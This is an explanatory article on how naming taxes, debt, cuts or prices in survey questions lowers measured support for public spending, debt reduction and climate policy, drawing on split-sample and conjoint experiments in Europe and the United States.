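# Cost-free and trade-off questions about policy support

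## What separates a cost-free question from one that names the trade-off?

A cost-free survey question asks whether people support a policy, such as more spending on hospitals, stricter rules on pollution or more help for the elderly, without naming any price, tax or sacrifice. A trade-off question names what the policy would cost, who would pay for it, or what people would have to give up.

Cost-free questions tend to attract a lot of support. According to Voice of the People's *The Federal Budget*, a digest of American polling, YouGov found in February 2025 that majorities wanted more federal spending in 24 of 40 areas, led by elderly care at 76%. No area had a majority in favor of cuts, though foreign aid came close at 49%. But when asked about taxes, people often oppose increases. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis described a Wisconsin poll in which about 70% of respondents strongly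 opposed cutting services for the elderly, while 81% opposed higher income taxes and 71% objected to a higher general sales tax. Each answer is understandable on its own, but together they leave a state with few ways to balance its budget.

### One programme, six wordings

In this invented example, a government is considering 50,000 more free places in public nurseries. A survey could ask people about the programme in at least six ways.

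| Version | Possible wording | What the respondent has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | "Should the government provide 50,000 more free nursery places?" | Whether more places would be a good thing |
| Bare reminder | "Public money is limited. Should the government provide the places?" | Whether the places matter enough when money is short |
| Stated price | "The places would cost each household £60 a year. Should the government provide them?" | The places against £60 |
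| Named tax | "The government would raise income tax to pay for the places. Should it provide them?" | The places against that tax and its effect on the people who pay it |
| Cut elsewhere | "The government would spend less on road repairs to pay for the places. Should it provide them?" | Nurseries against roads |
| Fixed budget | "Divide £100 among nurseries, roads, hospitals and police." | Each service against all the others |

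When the question mentions no cost, someone who would give up a good deal for nurseries and someone who would give up nothing can both answer yes, and the pollster cannot tell them apart. Both can also say yes to hospitals, roads and policing.

The bare reminder names no price, tax or sacrifice, so the question is still cost-free by the definition above. It does bring up opportunity cost, the benefit people forgo because the same money or effort cannot go to something else. But respondents decide for themselves what that benefit is, and may choose something they don't mind losing, such as government waste.

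A question that states a price gives the respondent a definite sum to weigh against the nurseries. Sixty pounds is a bigger sacrifice for a poor household than for a rich one, so two people who care equally about nurseries may still answer differently. Respondents still don't know how the government would collect the money unless the question also names a tax. People have views about the payment method, which is the way a government finances a policy, whether through a tax rise, debt or a cut to another programme, as well as about nurseries. Someone who likes the programme but dislikes income tax might reject a rise in income tax to fund it and accept a tax on tobacco. A pensioner who pays no income tax would be weighing a cost that falls on other people.

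If a question proposes paying for nursery places by cutting road repairs, no new money is needed, but the answer depends on the roads as much as on the nurseries. Someone who wants the places might say no because their street is full of potholes. Asking people to divide a fixed budget produces amounts instead of the yes or no that the other wordings produce. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) has used a looser form of this exercise, in which Americans could raise or lower general taxes and 32 areas of the federal spending that Congress decides each year.

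There is therefore no single figure for support "once people know the cost". The same public could give one level of support for nurseries when the question states a cost of £60 a household, another when it names income tax as the source of the money, and a third when the money would come from spending on roads.

### How researchers measure the difference

Researchers usually measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment. They randomly divide the people in a survey into groups and give each group a different version of the question. One half might get the nursery question with no cost mentioned, and the other half the version that mentions income tax. Nobody sees both, so nobody can adjust one answer to match the other. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in income, age, party and everything else, apart from random variation, so researchers can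 attribute a difference in the answers to the wording.

Suppose 70% say yes to the cost-free version and 50% say yes when the question names the tax. Support falls by 20 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. This is easy to confuse with the fall in the number of supporters, which is 29%. Some of any gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, two versions with equal true support would still differ by up to about 4.4 points in 19 out of 20 surveys. A 3-point gap would therefore mean little, but a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

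The 20 points are also a net figure. Some people might support the nurseries only if a tax pays for them, perhaps because they distrust unfunded promises, and they would shift in the opposite direction from everybody else. The experiment shows only that at least 20% of people would answer the two versions differently. It cannot identify them, because each person answered only one version.

Comparing a cost-free question with one that names the trade-off isolates the effect of the trade-off only if the two wordings match in every other respect. The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults that NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, shows how much other wording can matter. In every round from 1984 to 2004, it gave random parts of its sample different names for the same areas of public spending. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority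 Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled the answers of about 29,300 people. The share who thought the country was spending too little was 43.7 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor", and 26.3 points higher for "solving the problems of the big cities" than for "assistance to big cities". The two names for the space programme made no difference. Every group heard the same introduction, so costs did not cause these differences. A researcher who adds a tax to a question and also changes the name of the programme could easily mistake the effect of the name for the effect of the tax.

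A conjoint experiment varies several features of a policy at once. Respondents see two packages side by side and choose one. Each package might specify how many nursery places the government would provide, what each household would pay, and which tax would rise. A computer sets each feature at random for every package. After many people have made several choices each, researchers compare how often respondents chose packages with a given feature and packages without it. The other features balance out because they vary at random.

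If raising the price from £50 to £100 a household makes people 8 points less likely to choose a package, and raising the number of nursery places from 25,000 to 50,000 makes them 8 points more likely, then respondents on average value the extra 25,000 places at about £50 a year within that range. A single split-sample comparison of two wordings does not provide this rate of exchange. But when people must pick one of two packages, the average package wins half the time whatever the public thinks of nurseries, so winning 60% of contests does not mean that 60% of the public supports a package. To measure support, researchers have to add an option to do nothing or ask separately whether respondents favour each package.

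### Where the long-running surveys stand

The best-known questions on public spending fall somewhere between the six wordings. General Social Survey interviewers first tell people that the country faces many problems, "none of which can be solved easily or inexpensively". They then name each problem and ask whether the country is spending "too much money on it, too little money, or about the right amount". The survey has used this introduction since 1973. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* explains that survey staff avoid changing the wording of old questions so that changes in answers over time reflect changes in opinion.

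The word "inexpensively" serves the same purpose as the bare reminder in the nursery example. It appears once, before the list starts, and doesn't specify a tax or sacrifice. Respondents can still answer "too little" to every item.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which puts the same questions to people in many countries, goes a little further. Its module on the role of government has run since 1985 and, according to GESIS's *ISSP Data on the ‘Role of Government’ out now!*, covered 35 countries in 2016. The questionnaire for the 2026 round, ISSP's *Role of Government VI* (2025), repeats the 2016 spending question. It asks respondents whether they "would like to see more or less government spending" in eight areas, including health, education, defence and old age pensions, with five options from "spend much more" to "spend much less". It reminds them that if they choose "much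 more", "it might require a tax increase to pay for it". The American General Social Survey carries the same item, as its entry for *spenviro*, the environment question, shows.

The warning about tax applies only to the top answer, "spend much more". Anyone who wants more spending and would rather not think about tax can tick "spend more" instead. A writer at Econlib (2008), an economics site, also objected that the question never mentions that cuts could lower taxes. ARK's *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006* reports that 54% of respondents wanted to spend more on health and 27% much more. Some of the 54% may have been avoiding the tax and others may have wanted only a moderate increase, but the answers don't show how many were in each group.

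One comparison suggests that a mild tax warning has little effect on the total share of people who want more spending. In 1990 the General Social Survey put questions with and without the warning to the same people, about 1,200 of them. In *A Comparison of Two Governmental Spending Scales*, Smith (1994) compared the share answering "too little" without the warning with the share choosing "more" or "much more" with it. The figures were 72.4% and 72.5% for health, and 74.6% and 75.0% for education, but 75.6% and 61.5% for the environment. Smith attributed this gap to the order of the questions. The environment followed the unpopular space programme in one list, while in the other it came first, about 85 minutes later and just after a set of questions about jobs. The comparison gives no sign that the warning changed answers on health or education, but it cannot rule out an effect because the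 two lists also differed in their answer options and in whether people spoke or wrote their answers.

Other items in the same surveys come much closer to a real trade-off. In the General Social Survey's *taxspend* item, people choose between "reducing taxes or spending more on social programs". According to another post at Econlib (2008), about 60% chose the spending. In the survey's 2022 *hlthtax* item, people said how willing they would be to pay higher taxes to improve health care for everyone in the country. That question names a tax increase but doesn't specify which tax or how much.

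A single questionnaire can also mix the types. The ISSP's 2026 round has new items on whether governments should spend more to prevent damage from extreme weather and to support people who lose their homes to it. Neither item includes the tax warning that comes with the spending list a few pages earlier. Another new item is about higher taxes on fossil fuels, where the tax is itself the policy. Comparing support across these items therefore means comparing different kinds of question as well as different policies.

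### The "something for nothing" puzzle

Researchers worried about this well before most of these surveys existed. Mueller (1963), in *Public Attitudes Toward Fiscal Programs*, examined what sample surveys could reveal about attitudes to taxes and spending, including whether people's preferences were consistent with one another and stable. The issue became more pressing in the late 1970s, when Californians voted to cap their property taxes. The political scientist Jack Citrin titled a 1979 article *Do People Really Want Something for Nothing*. He and David Sears later wrote a book on the California tax revolt. According to *Will They Ever Stop Hating Taxes*, in *Democracy*, the book portrays the public as wanting as many government benefits as possible at as little cost as possible.

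*The "More for Less" Paradox* (Welch, 1985) reports a survey of more than 900 households in a midwestern state in early 1983. People wanted both lower taxes and more spending on a wide range of services, but they saw no contradiction. They believed the government could pay for the services by moving funds between programmes and raising some money from sources other than taxes, such as user fees. They may have been wrong about the sums, but a person who expects savings elsewhere to pay for nurseries is not asking for free nurseries. Welch concluded that the wish for a "free lunch" was less common than a simple comparison of the answers suggested.

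Early polls asked about taxes and spending separately, according to Brubaker's *How big a budget do the people prefer*. Later polls asked about the balance between the two, and later still pollsters tied particular programmes to the respondent's own tax bill. Even then, the answers could conflict. In one set of results from the 1990s, 90% were very or somewhat willing to pay higher taxes if all the money went to education, and 51% were willing to see education spending fall if it meant lower taxes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41% agreed to both.

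Tuxhorn, D'Attoma and Steinmo (2022), in *Assessing the stability of fiscal attitudes*, report that some researchers still study attitudes to spending and taxes together, while others study each alone. The choice depends on what a researcher thinks an answer measures. People who say yes to nurseries when no cost is mentioned may value them, rank them above other programmes, or believe that the money is already there. People who say no to nurseries funded by a tax rise may object to the nurseries or the tax, or doubt that the government would spend the money as promised. Anyone using either answer to decide a policy first needs to know which of these it measures.

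## How far does support for public spending fall when taxes, debt or cuts are named?

When the General Social Survey added a tax warning to one answer option in 1990, support for more education spending stayed at about 75%. European researchers later put the cost into the statement itself, so respondents could not agree to the policy without agreeing to the cost. With this wording, support for education spending fell by 19 to 47 percentage points, depending on how it would be funded.

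### Education spending in eight European countries

The figures come from a telephone survey of almost 9,000 adults in Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2014. Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2017), in *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states*, used it to study social investment, which means public spending that builds people's skills for the future, such as education and childcare. Garritzmann, Neimanns and Busemeyer (2021), in *Public opinion towards welfare state reform*, worked with the same survey and give the exact wording. A random draw decided which of four statements each person heard:

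- "The government should increase spending on education."
- The same statement, with "even if that implies higher taxes" at the end.
- The same statement, with "even if that implies a higher public debt" at the end.
- The same statement, with "even if that implies cutting back spending in other areas such as pensions" at the end.

People answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The 2021 article counts both levels of agreement as support and groups "neither agree nor disagree" with opposition. A fall in support may therefore include people who are undecided as well as people who reject the policy at that cost.

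*Education a top priority* (2017), a University of Konstanz press release, reports that just over 73% of people supported more spending on education when the question mentioned no cost. Support fell by 19 points to 54% when the question mentioned higher taxes, by 31 points to 42% with higher public debt, and by 46 points to 27% with cuts elsewhere. About 2,200 people heard each version, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points between groups.

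In *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns later reported slightly different figures for the experiment: 72% support when no cost was named, 48% with taxes, 41% with debt and 25% with cuts. They might have weighted the countries or treated "don't know" answers differently. Three of the four figures barely change, but support with taxes drops from just above half to just below it. The press release concluded that a majority of Europeans would accept higher taxes to fund education, but it is safer to say that about half would.

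In both sets of figures, support falls most when new spending is funded by cuts to other programmes, less with debt and least with taxes. Busemeyer and Garritzmann likewise conclude that support drops most when social transfers (payments such as pensions and unemployment benefits) have to shrink to fund the new spending. The wording probably contributed to this, because the statements about taxes and debt are general, while the one about cuts mentions pensions, which shared the top priority with education in *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity* (2022). Cuts to something less popular might have reduced support less.

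Most of the 73% may really have wanted more spending on education, even though support was lower when a payment method was named. Each person heard only one method, so someone who refused to take money from pensions might have accepted a tax rise, and someone who refused a tax rise might have accepted debt. The three levels of support, 54%, 42% and 27%, add up to 123%, so they could cover everyone who supported the policy when no cost was mentioned. The experiment is also consistent with almost complete overlap, in which case only a little over half the public would accept at least one of the three methods. It does show that a government that settles on one method, described in these words, should expect to lose a good part of the support that the cost-free question suggested.

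The fall also differed between countries. In Germany, where support started lower, 60% supported more education spending and 44% would accept higher taxes for it, a fall of 16 points. In Sweden the fall was relatively small. National results are less certain than the total because each country had only 1,000 to 1,500 respondents, or roughly 250 to 375 for each statement. Chance could produce a gap of 7 to 9 points between groups that small.

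People seemed more willing to pay when they knew which part of the education system would get the money. Across the eight countries, 62% wanted more spending on general schools, and the same share wanted more on vocational training. When asked about additional taxes, 57% were willing to pay them for schools and 54% for vocational training. These gaps of 5 and 8 points are much smaller than the 19-point gap for education in general, although differences between the questions may explain part of this. *A Loud but Noisy Signal?*, the researchers' book on the project, calls support for education-related taxes "astonishingly high".

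The same survey asked about moving money from one part of the welfare state to another. Interviewers described a government plan to spend 10% more on either education or support for families with young children, paid for by cutting either unemployment benefits or old-age pensions. Using the survey, Neimanns, Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2018), in *How popular are social investment policies really?*, found that people generally dislike cutting one kind of social spending to expand another, though how much varies considerably with the programmes and the person. Self-interest, ideology and the combination of the two help to explain who accepts such an exchange. Comparing the four versions of the plan can show which exchanges meet the most resistance, but not how far naming a cut lowers support, because there was no cost-free version.

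### The answer depends on who pays

The European survey wording "even if that implies higher taxes" did not specify whose taxes would rise. Zacher (2024) focused on that question in *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?*, asking Americans about new benefits alone, tax increases alone, and bundles that tied a benefit to a particular tax.

*Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* (Dolan, 2025), a news report, describes Zacher's online survey of 1,201 people in late 2022 and early 2023. Zacher deliberately recruited many affluent respondents, and 382 had household incomes above $200,000. Each person saw one of two lists of benefits, chosen at random, and the same five tax increases. The benefits ranged from an $11 minimum wage to single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, and included money for schools, public pre-kindergarten, housing,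 health care and renewable energy. The tax increases included one on incomes above $1 million, one on incomes above $200,000, one on capital gains and one on all incomes. People rated each item and each bundle from 0 to 100.

A majority supported public pre-kindergarten when the question mentioned no tax. Support was nearly 30 points lower when the same programme required higher taxes at every income level. No benefit paired with a tax increase for everyone reached 50% support. Popular benefits such as education and renewable energy won majorities, some well above 50%, when the tax applied only to incomes above $1 million. Zacher describes support as tepid when the tax started at $200,000.

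Zacher reports that, across the study, support for a benefit could differ by 17 to 23 points depending on the cost attached. Dolan reports a larger fall of 30 points for pre-kindergarten, which is not typical and may come from a different kind of comparison.

Whether support falls in this study depends on the tax. A household with an income of $60,000 would not directly pay a tax on incomes above $1 million. Although the question names a cost, for that household it is much closer to a cost-free question than to one about its own taxes. Majority support for such a bundle shows that people approve of the programme and of that way of paying for it, but not that they would give up anything themselves. Support declines as the tax reaches further down the income scale and more respondents would have to pay it.

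A tax can also lose support when it is paired with a programme. Dolan reports that taxes on the wealthy were sometimes more popular alone than in such a bundle. Someone may want millionaires to pay more but not want the money spent on renewable energy.

Comparing Zacher's results with the European ones has one weakness. Dolan's description suggests that the same people rated policies both alone and in bundles. Unlike people in a split-sample experiment, they could have exaggerated the difference between their ratings, or reduced it to be consistent.

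### Promises to cut debt lose support too

In the studies so far, support for a bigger government programme falls when the question mentions a cost. Cost-free questions can overstate support for austerity as well as for bigger government.

In *Do citizens care about government debt?*, Bremer and Bürgisser (2022) used an online panel to survey 1,200 eligible voters in each of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2018. Each respondent rated one of three randomly assigned statements on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counted as support. The first was "The government should reduce the level of government debt". The second added "even if that implies lower government spending", and the third added "even if that implies higher taxes".

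When the question mentioned no trade-off, 73% wanted the government to reduce its debt. Support fell 23 points to 50% when this meant lower spending, and 40 points to 33% when it meant higher taxes. The average score also fell, from 7.2 to 5.6 with lower spending and 4.6 with higher taxes, so the result doesn't depend on where the researchers drew the line between support and opposition.

The starting figure of 73% matches the cost-free figure for education spending in the earlier survey, which included all four of these countries. Judging by cost-free answers, Europeans want governments to spend more on education and owe less. A government can do both by raising taxes or cutting other spending, but either step loses a good deal of support.

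The 73% agreement that the government should cut debt is more surprising given the order of the questionnaire. Before respondents saw that statement, which mentioned no trade-off, they had all just made five choices between balanced budget packages, in which every spending increase or tax cut had to be paid for.

Bansak, Bechtel and Margalit argued in 2021 that austerity is a popular response to economic crises. Bremer and Bürgisser object that experiments like theirs compare different mixtures of spending cuts and tax rises but keep the level of debt fixed, so respondents cannot say that they would rather not reduce the debt.

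Bremer and Bürgisser ran a conjoint experiment with five package choices. Each package specified whether pension spending, education spending, income tax for everyone, income tax for top earners, value added tax and government debt would rise, fall or stay the same. The researchers removed 588 of the 729 possible combinations because they did not balance, leaving 141.

Reducing debt made no difference to how often people chose a package, and increasing it lowered the chance by only 1.7 points compared with no change. Raising everyone's income tax lowered it by 6.8 points, and raising value added tax lowered it by 6.4. Cuts to pensions or education also made packages less popular, but by less than these general tax rises. Raising taxes on top earners made a package 11.3 points more popular, while lowering them made it 11.1 points less popular. Europeans, like the Americans Zacher studied,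 react very differently to a tax on everybody and a tax on a few.

In the education experiment, support fell most when cuts were named, and it fell far more for debt than for taxes. In the packages, general taxes reduce support the most and debt hardly matters. The surveys covered different sets of countries four years apart, but the form of the question is probably the main reason for the difference. A person who hears "even if that implies a higher public debt" has only that drawback to consider, and most people think debt is bad. In a package, debt appears alongside changes in income tax and pensions, which affect household budgets more directly. A government that chose to borrow because of the package results could still face opposition if its critics talked only about the debt.

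### Who reacts most to the cost

Trust in government helps explain who accepts a cost, but only for some costs. Garritzmann, Neimanns and Busemeyer expected trust to matter because social investment requires people to pay now for benefits that may take decades to arrive, and people who trust the government have less reason to fear that the benefits will never come. Their European survey asked how satisfied people were with their government's performance, which they used as a proxy for trust.

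Satisfied and dissatisfied people gave similar answers to the cost-free statement on education and to the statements about taxes and debt, although the researchers had expected satisfaction to raise support for the tax version. Satisfied people were more supportive when the money would come from other social programmes. Support for education funded by cuts in areas such as pensions was about 3 points higher for each step up the five-point satisfaction scale. Across all the questions about moving money between programmes, typical satisfied and dissatisfied people differed by up to 8 points, or 6.5 after the researchers accounted for income, age, political views and other characteristics.

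The effect appeared even among pensioners, people over 60 and unemployed people facing cuts to their own benefits. Their support rose by nearly 7 points between the lowest and highest levels of satisfaction with the government, although it stayed below that of everybody else. The researchers expected left-wing respondents to object to any cut in benefits. Left-wing respondents were about 3 points less supportive than others when they were dissatisfied with the government, but the gap disappeared among satisfied respondents.

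As a check, the researchers reversed the exchange and asked one random group about cutting education and family spending to pay for pensions and unemployment benefits. Satisfaction made no significant difference there, which suggests that satisfied people don't simply agree with whatever the government might do. An analysis of European Social Survey data from 22 countries also supported their argument. But the researchers randomly assigned the wording of the questions, not satisfaction, so satisfied people may differ from dissatisfied people in ways that the analysis missed. Even if satisfaction does soften the fall in support, the effect is small. It is eight points, about a sixth of the 46 points by which support for education spending fell when the statement mentioned cuts.

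Income matters most when the question makes clear that people with high incomes will pay. In Zacher's survey, affluent Americans withdrew much of their support when a bundle raised taxes on households like theirs, even if the benefit was popular. This happened within both parties, and the gap between richer and poorer Republicans was especially large. By contrast, in Bremer and Bürgisser's experiment, where the statement didn't say who would pay, high-income respondents were the most willing to accept higher taxes to reduce debt, though differences between income groups were small. Even the wealthiest respondents liked packages that raised top income tax. Bremer and Bürgisser suggest that these respondents were either altruistic or assumed they wouldn't have to pay it.

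Political views shape both the cost-free answers and the reactions to costs. When the statement gave no cost, 78% of right-wing respondents supported reducing debt, compared with 68% of left-wing respondents. Left-wing respondents reacted more strongly to the mention of spending cuts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, right-wing respondents did not react more strongly to the mention of taxes. *A Loud but Noisy Signal?* finds that the most consistent divide on education spending is between supporters of different parties.

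In other cases, naming the cost brought groups closer together. When the statement named no cost, support for reducing government debt was highest in Italy, which had the highest debt of the four countries, and lowest in Germany, which had the lowest. Naming a cost reduced support more in Italy and Spain than in Britain and Germany, and most of the difference between countries disappeared, so a cost-free poll would have exaggerated how much they disagreed. The main exceptions were that Spaniards were less willing than others to accept spending cuts and that Britons were slightly more willing than Germans to accept higher taxes.

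### Defence spending

European governments now face the same choice over defence. In the 2014 survey, only 20% of people across the eight countries wanted to spend more on it, compared with almost 80% for education. IP Quarterly's *What Germans Think About Debt Brake Reform* more recently reported that 57% of Germans wanted more investment in defence and 87% wanted more in education. Majorities also favoured more investment in transport, health, domestic security and energy infrastructure. The two surveys covered different populations, and the earlier one used the word "spending" where the later one used "investment", which may sound more attractive, so the change from 20% to 57% is only a rough guide to how far opinion has moved.

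The 57% support for defence spending comes from a cost-free question, and a fall of 8 points would end the majority. In the education and debt experiments, the smallest fall across all countries combined was 19 points, among people told about higher taxes for education. Support for defence might fall less if people see it as urgent, but a government would be taking a considerable risk if it treated the 57% as approval for a tax rise or a cut in benefits.

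The same poll doesn't show which other programmes Germans would be willing to cut. Only 39% wanted more investment in social security, but some of the others may still oppose cuts to it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about defence and welfare in the same question. Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte (2025), in *'Guns versus butter' in public opinion*, treat the choice between the two as a political conflict in its own right.

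### The falls side by side

The studies used different answer scales and worded the tax differently. The tax in Zacher's bundle explicitly applied to everyone, while the European statements mentioned only "higher taxes". Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little.

| Study | Policy and support with no cost | Cost in the question | Support with the cost | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
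| Busemeyer and Garritzmann, eight European countries, 2014 | More education spending, 73% | Higher taxes | 54% | 19 |
| | | Higher public debt | 42% | 31 |
| | | Cuts in areas such as pensions | 27% | 46 |
| Garritzmann and colleagues, later figures for the same experiment | More education spending, 72% | Higher taxes | 48% | 24 |
| | | Higher public debt | 41% | 31 |
| | | Cuts in areas such as pensions | 25% | 47 |
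| *Education a top priority*, Germany only, 2014 | More education spending, 60% | Higher taxes | 44% | 16 |
| Bremer and Bürgisser, four European countries, 2018 | Less government debt, 73% | Lower government spending | 50% | 23 |
| | | Higher taxes | 33% | 40 |
| Zacher, United States, 2022–23, as Dolan reports it | Public pre-kindergarten, a majority | Higher taxes at all income levels | Below 50% | Nearly 30 |

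## How far does support for climate policy and regulation fall when the price is named?

The cost of a climate policy is often harder to see than the cost of spending more on schools. Respondents who stop to think can work out that money for schools has to come from taxes, debt or another programme. But a government that requires better insulation in new homes spends almost nothing itself, and buyers pay for the insulation in the price of the home. If a pollster asks about the insulation rule without mentioning house prices, respondents may not realise that it has a cost.

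Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, measured how much support for climate policy changes when a question mentions costs.

### Sixteen climate policies in 38 versions

The polling company YouGov surveyed 6,119 adults online in mid-2021, a little over 1,500 each in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland. The survey covered 16 policies, most of them from Fit for 55, the European Union's plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. They included taxes on fossil fuels, bans on petrol and diesel cars, efficiency rules for buildings, and subsidies for renewable energy. The researchers wrote one to four versions of each policy, 38 in all, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen version of every policy on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6.

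In some of the costly versions, the researchers kept the policy the same and added a consequence, such as a higher purchase price for goods that meet an efficiency standard or the extra tax needed to pay for a subsidy. In others, they described a somewhat different policy that would cost more. The experiment therefore measures reactions to costs in general, and does not always isolate the effect of mentioning a cost that the policy would have had anyway.

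Across all the policies, the costly versions scored about a third of a point lower than other versions of the same policy. For most individual policies, the fall was at least half a point. The overall fall is probably smaller because scores for a handful of policies hardly changed.

A fall of a third of a point is difficult to convert into a number of lost supporters. It could mean that one person in three moved down one step. The share in favour would fall by 33 percentage points if they all moved from mild support to the neutral midpoint, but would not change if they all moved from the strongest support to the next step down. So the result can't be compared directly with the falls of 19 to 47 points in the European experiment on education spending.

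Relative to the length of each scale, mentioning costs lowered the average score in the climate survey by at most about half as much as in Bremer and Bürgisser's experiment on government debt. In the debt experiment, the average score on a scale from 0 to 10 fell by 1.6 points (16% of the scale) when the statement mentioned lower spending and by 2.6 points (26%) when it mentioned higher taxes. On the climate scale, a third of a point is under 6% and half a point is about 8%. The smaller effect is not surprising, since telling people that an appliance may cost more is much milder than telling them that taxes will rise.

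Regulations were generally the most popular type of policy and taxes the least, with bans and subsidies in between. Three of the four most popular policies were efficiency rules for vehicles, efficiency rules for buildings and a requirement for clean electricity. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025), a press release on the study, attributes the popularity of such rules to their costs being less visible than those of a tax. The researchers suggest that politicians should use these measures more and be honest about what they cost. It is hard to do both without losing some support, because support for most policies fell when the question drew attention to the cost. A minister who explains that an efficiency rule will make new cars more expensive gives up part of the rule's advantage over a tax.

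### Policies that hardly moved

A ban on fossil-fuel cars was the second least popular of the 16 policies, and mentioning its cost did not change support. Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that people may object to something else about the ban, such as the inconvenience of electric cars. Low support also has less room to fall, because people who already strongly oppose a policy cannot give it a lower score when the question adds a cost.

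Building new nuclear power stations was the least popular policy overall, although it was fairly popular in Sweden. The cost again had little or no effect on support, possibly because people were thinking about safety.

Support for making farmers set land aside for nature was also low and changed little. Respondents may have expected farmers to bear the cost, without considering that farmers could charge more for food. Carbon tariffs, which are taxes on imports produced in polluting ways, were more acceptable than other taxes, and mentioning costs reduced support for them only slightly. The same reasoning could explain this, since importers pay the tariff and few people seem to recognise that shoppers may end up paying for it.

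The explanation is probably different for a ban on selling inefficient household appliances. Such a ban might raise the price of a new fridge, but the fridge would use less electricity. People who heard about the higher price may have assumed that lower bills would make up for it.

These explanations are plausible guesses, since the experiment did not test why people answered as they did. The researchers also described costs differently for different policies, so a small change in support may only mean that the sentence about cost was weak. Still, the results suggest that support falls least when people have stronger objections than cost, think someone else will pay, or expect to get the money back. If support doesn't fall when a poll mentions a cost, that doesn't mean the public would accept any cost for that policy.

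### A fuel tax that gained support

Higher taxes on fossil fuels are already a cost, so the researchers kept the basic question unchanged and wrote other versions in which cuts elsewhere would compensate for the increase. Support rose, and with compensation, taxes were no longer unusually unpopular compared with the other policies.

This means people who hear only "higher taxes on fossil fuels" tend not to assume that the government will return the money. If they had assumed it, hearing about the compensation would have made no difference. One possible explanation for wording effects in general is that people imagine costs the question leaves out. Here the imagined cost seems to have lowered support, so the basic question understated how many people would accept a fuel tax with matching cuts to other taxes.

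Some of the increase in support when a policy includes compensation may be support for lower taxes elsewhere. A driver who resents income tax might welcome a fuel tax that comes with an income tax cut while caring little about emissions.

The promise of compensation may also work less well outside a survey. Fairbrother and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mildenberger and colleagues, which found that returning the revenue from carbon pricing in Canada and Switzerland had little if any positive effect on public acceptance. Survey respondents are told that the compensation will happen, while taxpayers have to notice the payment and believe that it will continue. *How to Avoid Another Yellow Vests Movement* (2023) recounts how the French government withdrew a planned diesel tax after it set off the Yellow Vests protests. Many of the protesters accepted the need for climate policy but thought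 that this tax would fall hardest on people who were already struggling.

### Why distrustful people react more strongly

Fairbrother and colleagues measured political trust by asking people nine questions about politicians in their own country, such as whether those politicians tell the truth, do their jobs well and mostly serve themselves. Trust was low, and when asked whether politicians tell the truth, people in the four countries most often chose "not at all".

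Trust made little difference to support unless a version mentioned costs. The most trusting people supported versions that mentioned costs almost as much as those that did not, while people with little trust supported them much less. This pattern appeared in all four countries and remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, left-right ideology, nationalist attitudes and support for nationalist parties. For the fossil fuel tax, the gap between people with high and low trust was wider in the basic version than in the compensated ones, because trust mattered more when the policy looked expensive.

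The researchers explain this by treating trust as a mental shortcut. Most people can't calculate whether a building regulation is worth its cost, so they judge the politicians who propose it instead. People who think politicians are competent and honest can expect some benefit in return for a higher price, while those who think politicians waste or steal public money see only the price.

In the press release, Fairbrother says that people with low trust are more likely to overestimate what climate policies cost. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the researchers analysed support for each policy and did not compare people's cost estimates with the true costs. If distrustful people always expected high costs, they should also have been less supportive than trusting people when no cost was mentioned. That was true of the fuel tax, where the cost is obvious, but the two groups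 hardly differed on most of the other policies. Distrustful people may not have thought about a regulation's costs until the question mentioned them, and then doubted that they would get much for their money.

Other research gives less support to the trust result. In the European experiment on education spending, satisfaction with the government made little difference to how people reacted to a tax, though people can be satisfied with a government's performance without believing that politicians are honest. A closer comparison is the German conjoint experiment in *Political trust and climate policy choice* (Devine, Stoker and Jennings, 2024). The researchers expected trusting citizens to be more willing to choose climate policies that impose costs, but found little evidence that trust changed how people reacted to a policy's cost to the economy, its time horizon or its complexity. They suggest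 that respondents had less need to use trust as a shortcut because a conjoint experiment gives them more information than a single question does. If so, trust may matter most in surveys with one-line descriptions, and in the quick judgments that most people make about policies they have barely heard of.

None of these researchers could assign trust at random, so part of the gap may have another cause. But if Fairbrother and colleagues are right about trust, cost-free polls could miss a change in what the public will tolerate. Bruegel's *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver* (2025) uses a 2024 survey of nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries and compares the results with 2020. The vast majority still supported action on climate change, but many were losing faith that governments could make the transition effective and fair. When trust falls like this,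 support in principle could stay high while willingness to bear the costs declines.

### When the question states an amount

Most of the climate versions in the four-country survey implied a cost without giving a figure. When researchers state the cost and vary it, a higher cost reduces support further. In *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust*, an experiment archived at the University of Gothenburg, a higher financial cost substantially lowered support for a climate policy, but a political party's endorsement had no effect.

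Political scientists have also included household costs in conjoint experiments on international climate agreements. Bechtel and Scheve randomly varied the cost and other features of an agreement in their 2013 article, *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*. A later experiment, *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, used a similar method in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between two scenarios that set out what their own country and other major economies would do, the average monthly cost to households, how that cost would be spread over time, and whether the revenue would go towards cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. Respondents can accept a higher bill in return for, say, more effort from other countries, which is much closer to a real negotiation than asking whether their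 country should join an agreement.

A similar experiment about vaccines shows how sensitive people can be to small costs. In April 2021, researchers asked about 1,750 American adults to choose between pairs of international agreements to vaccinate people around the world. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports that the cost to American households affected their choices more than any other feature of the agreements. An agreement that cost each household $5 was 7 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that cost $1, and an agreement that cost $20 was 18 points less likely.

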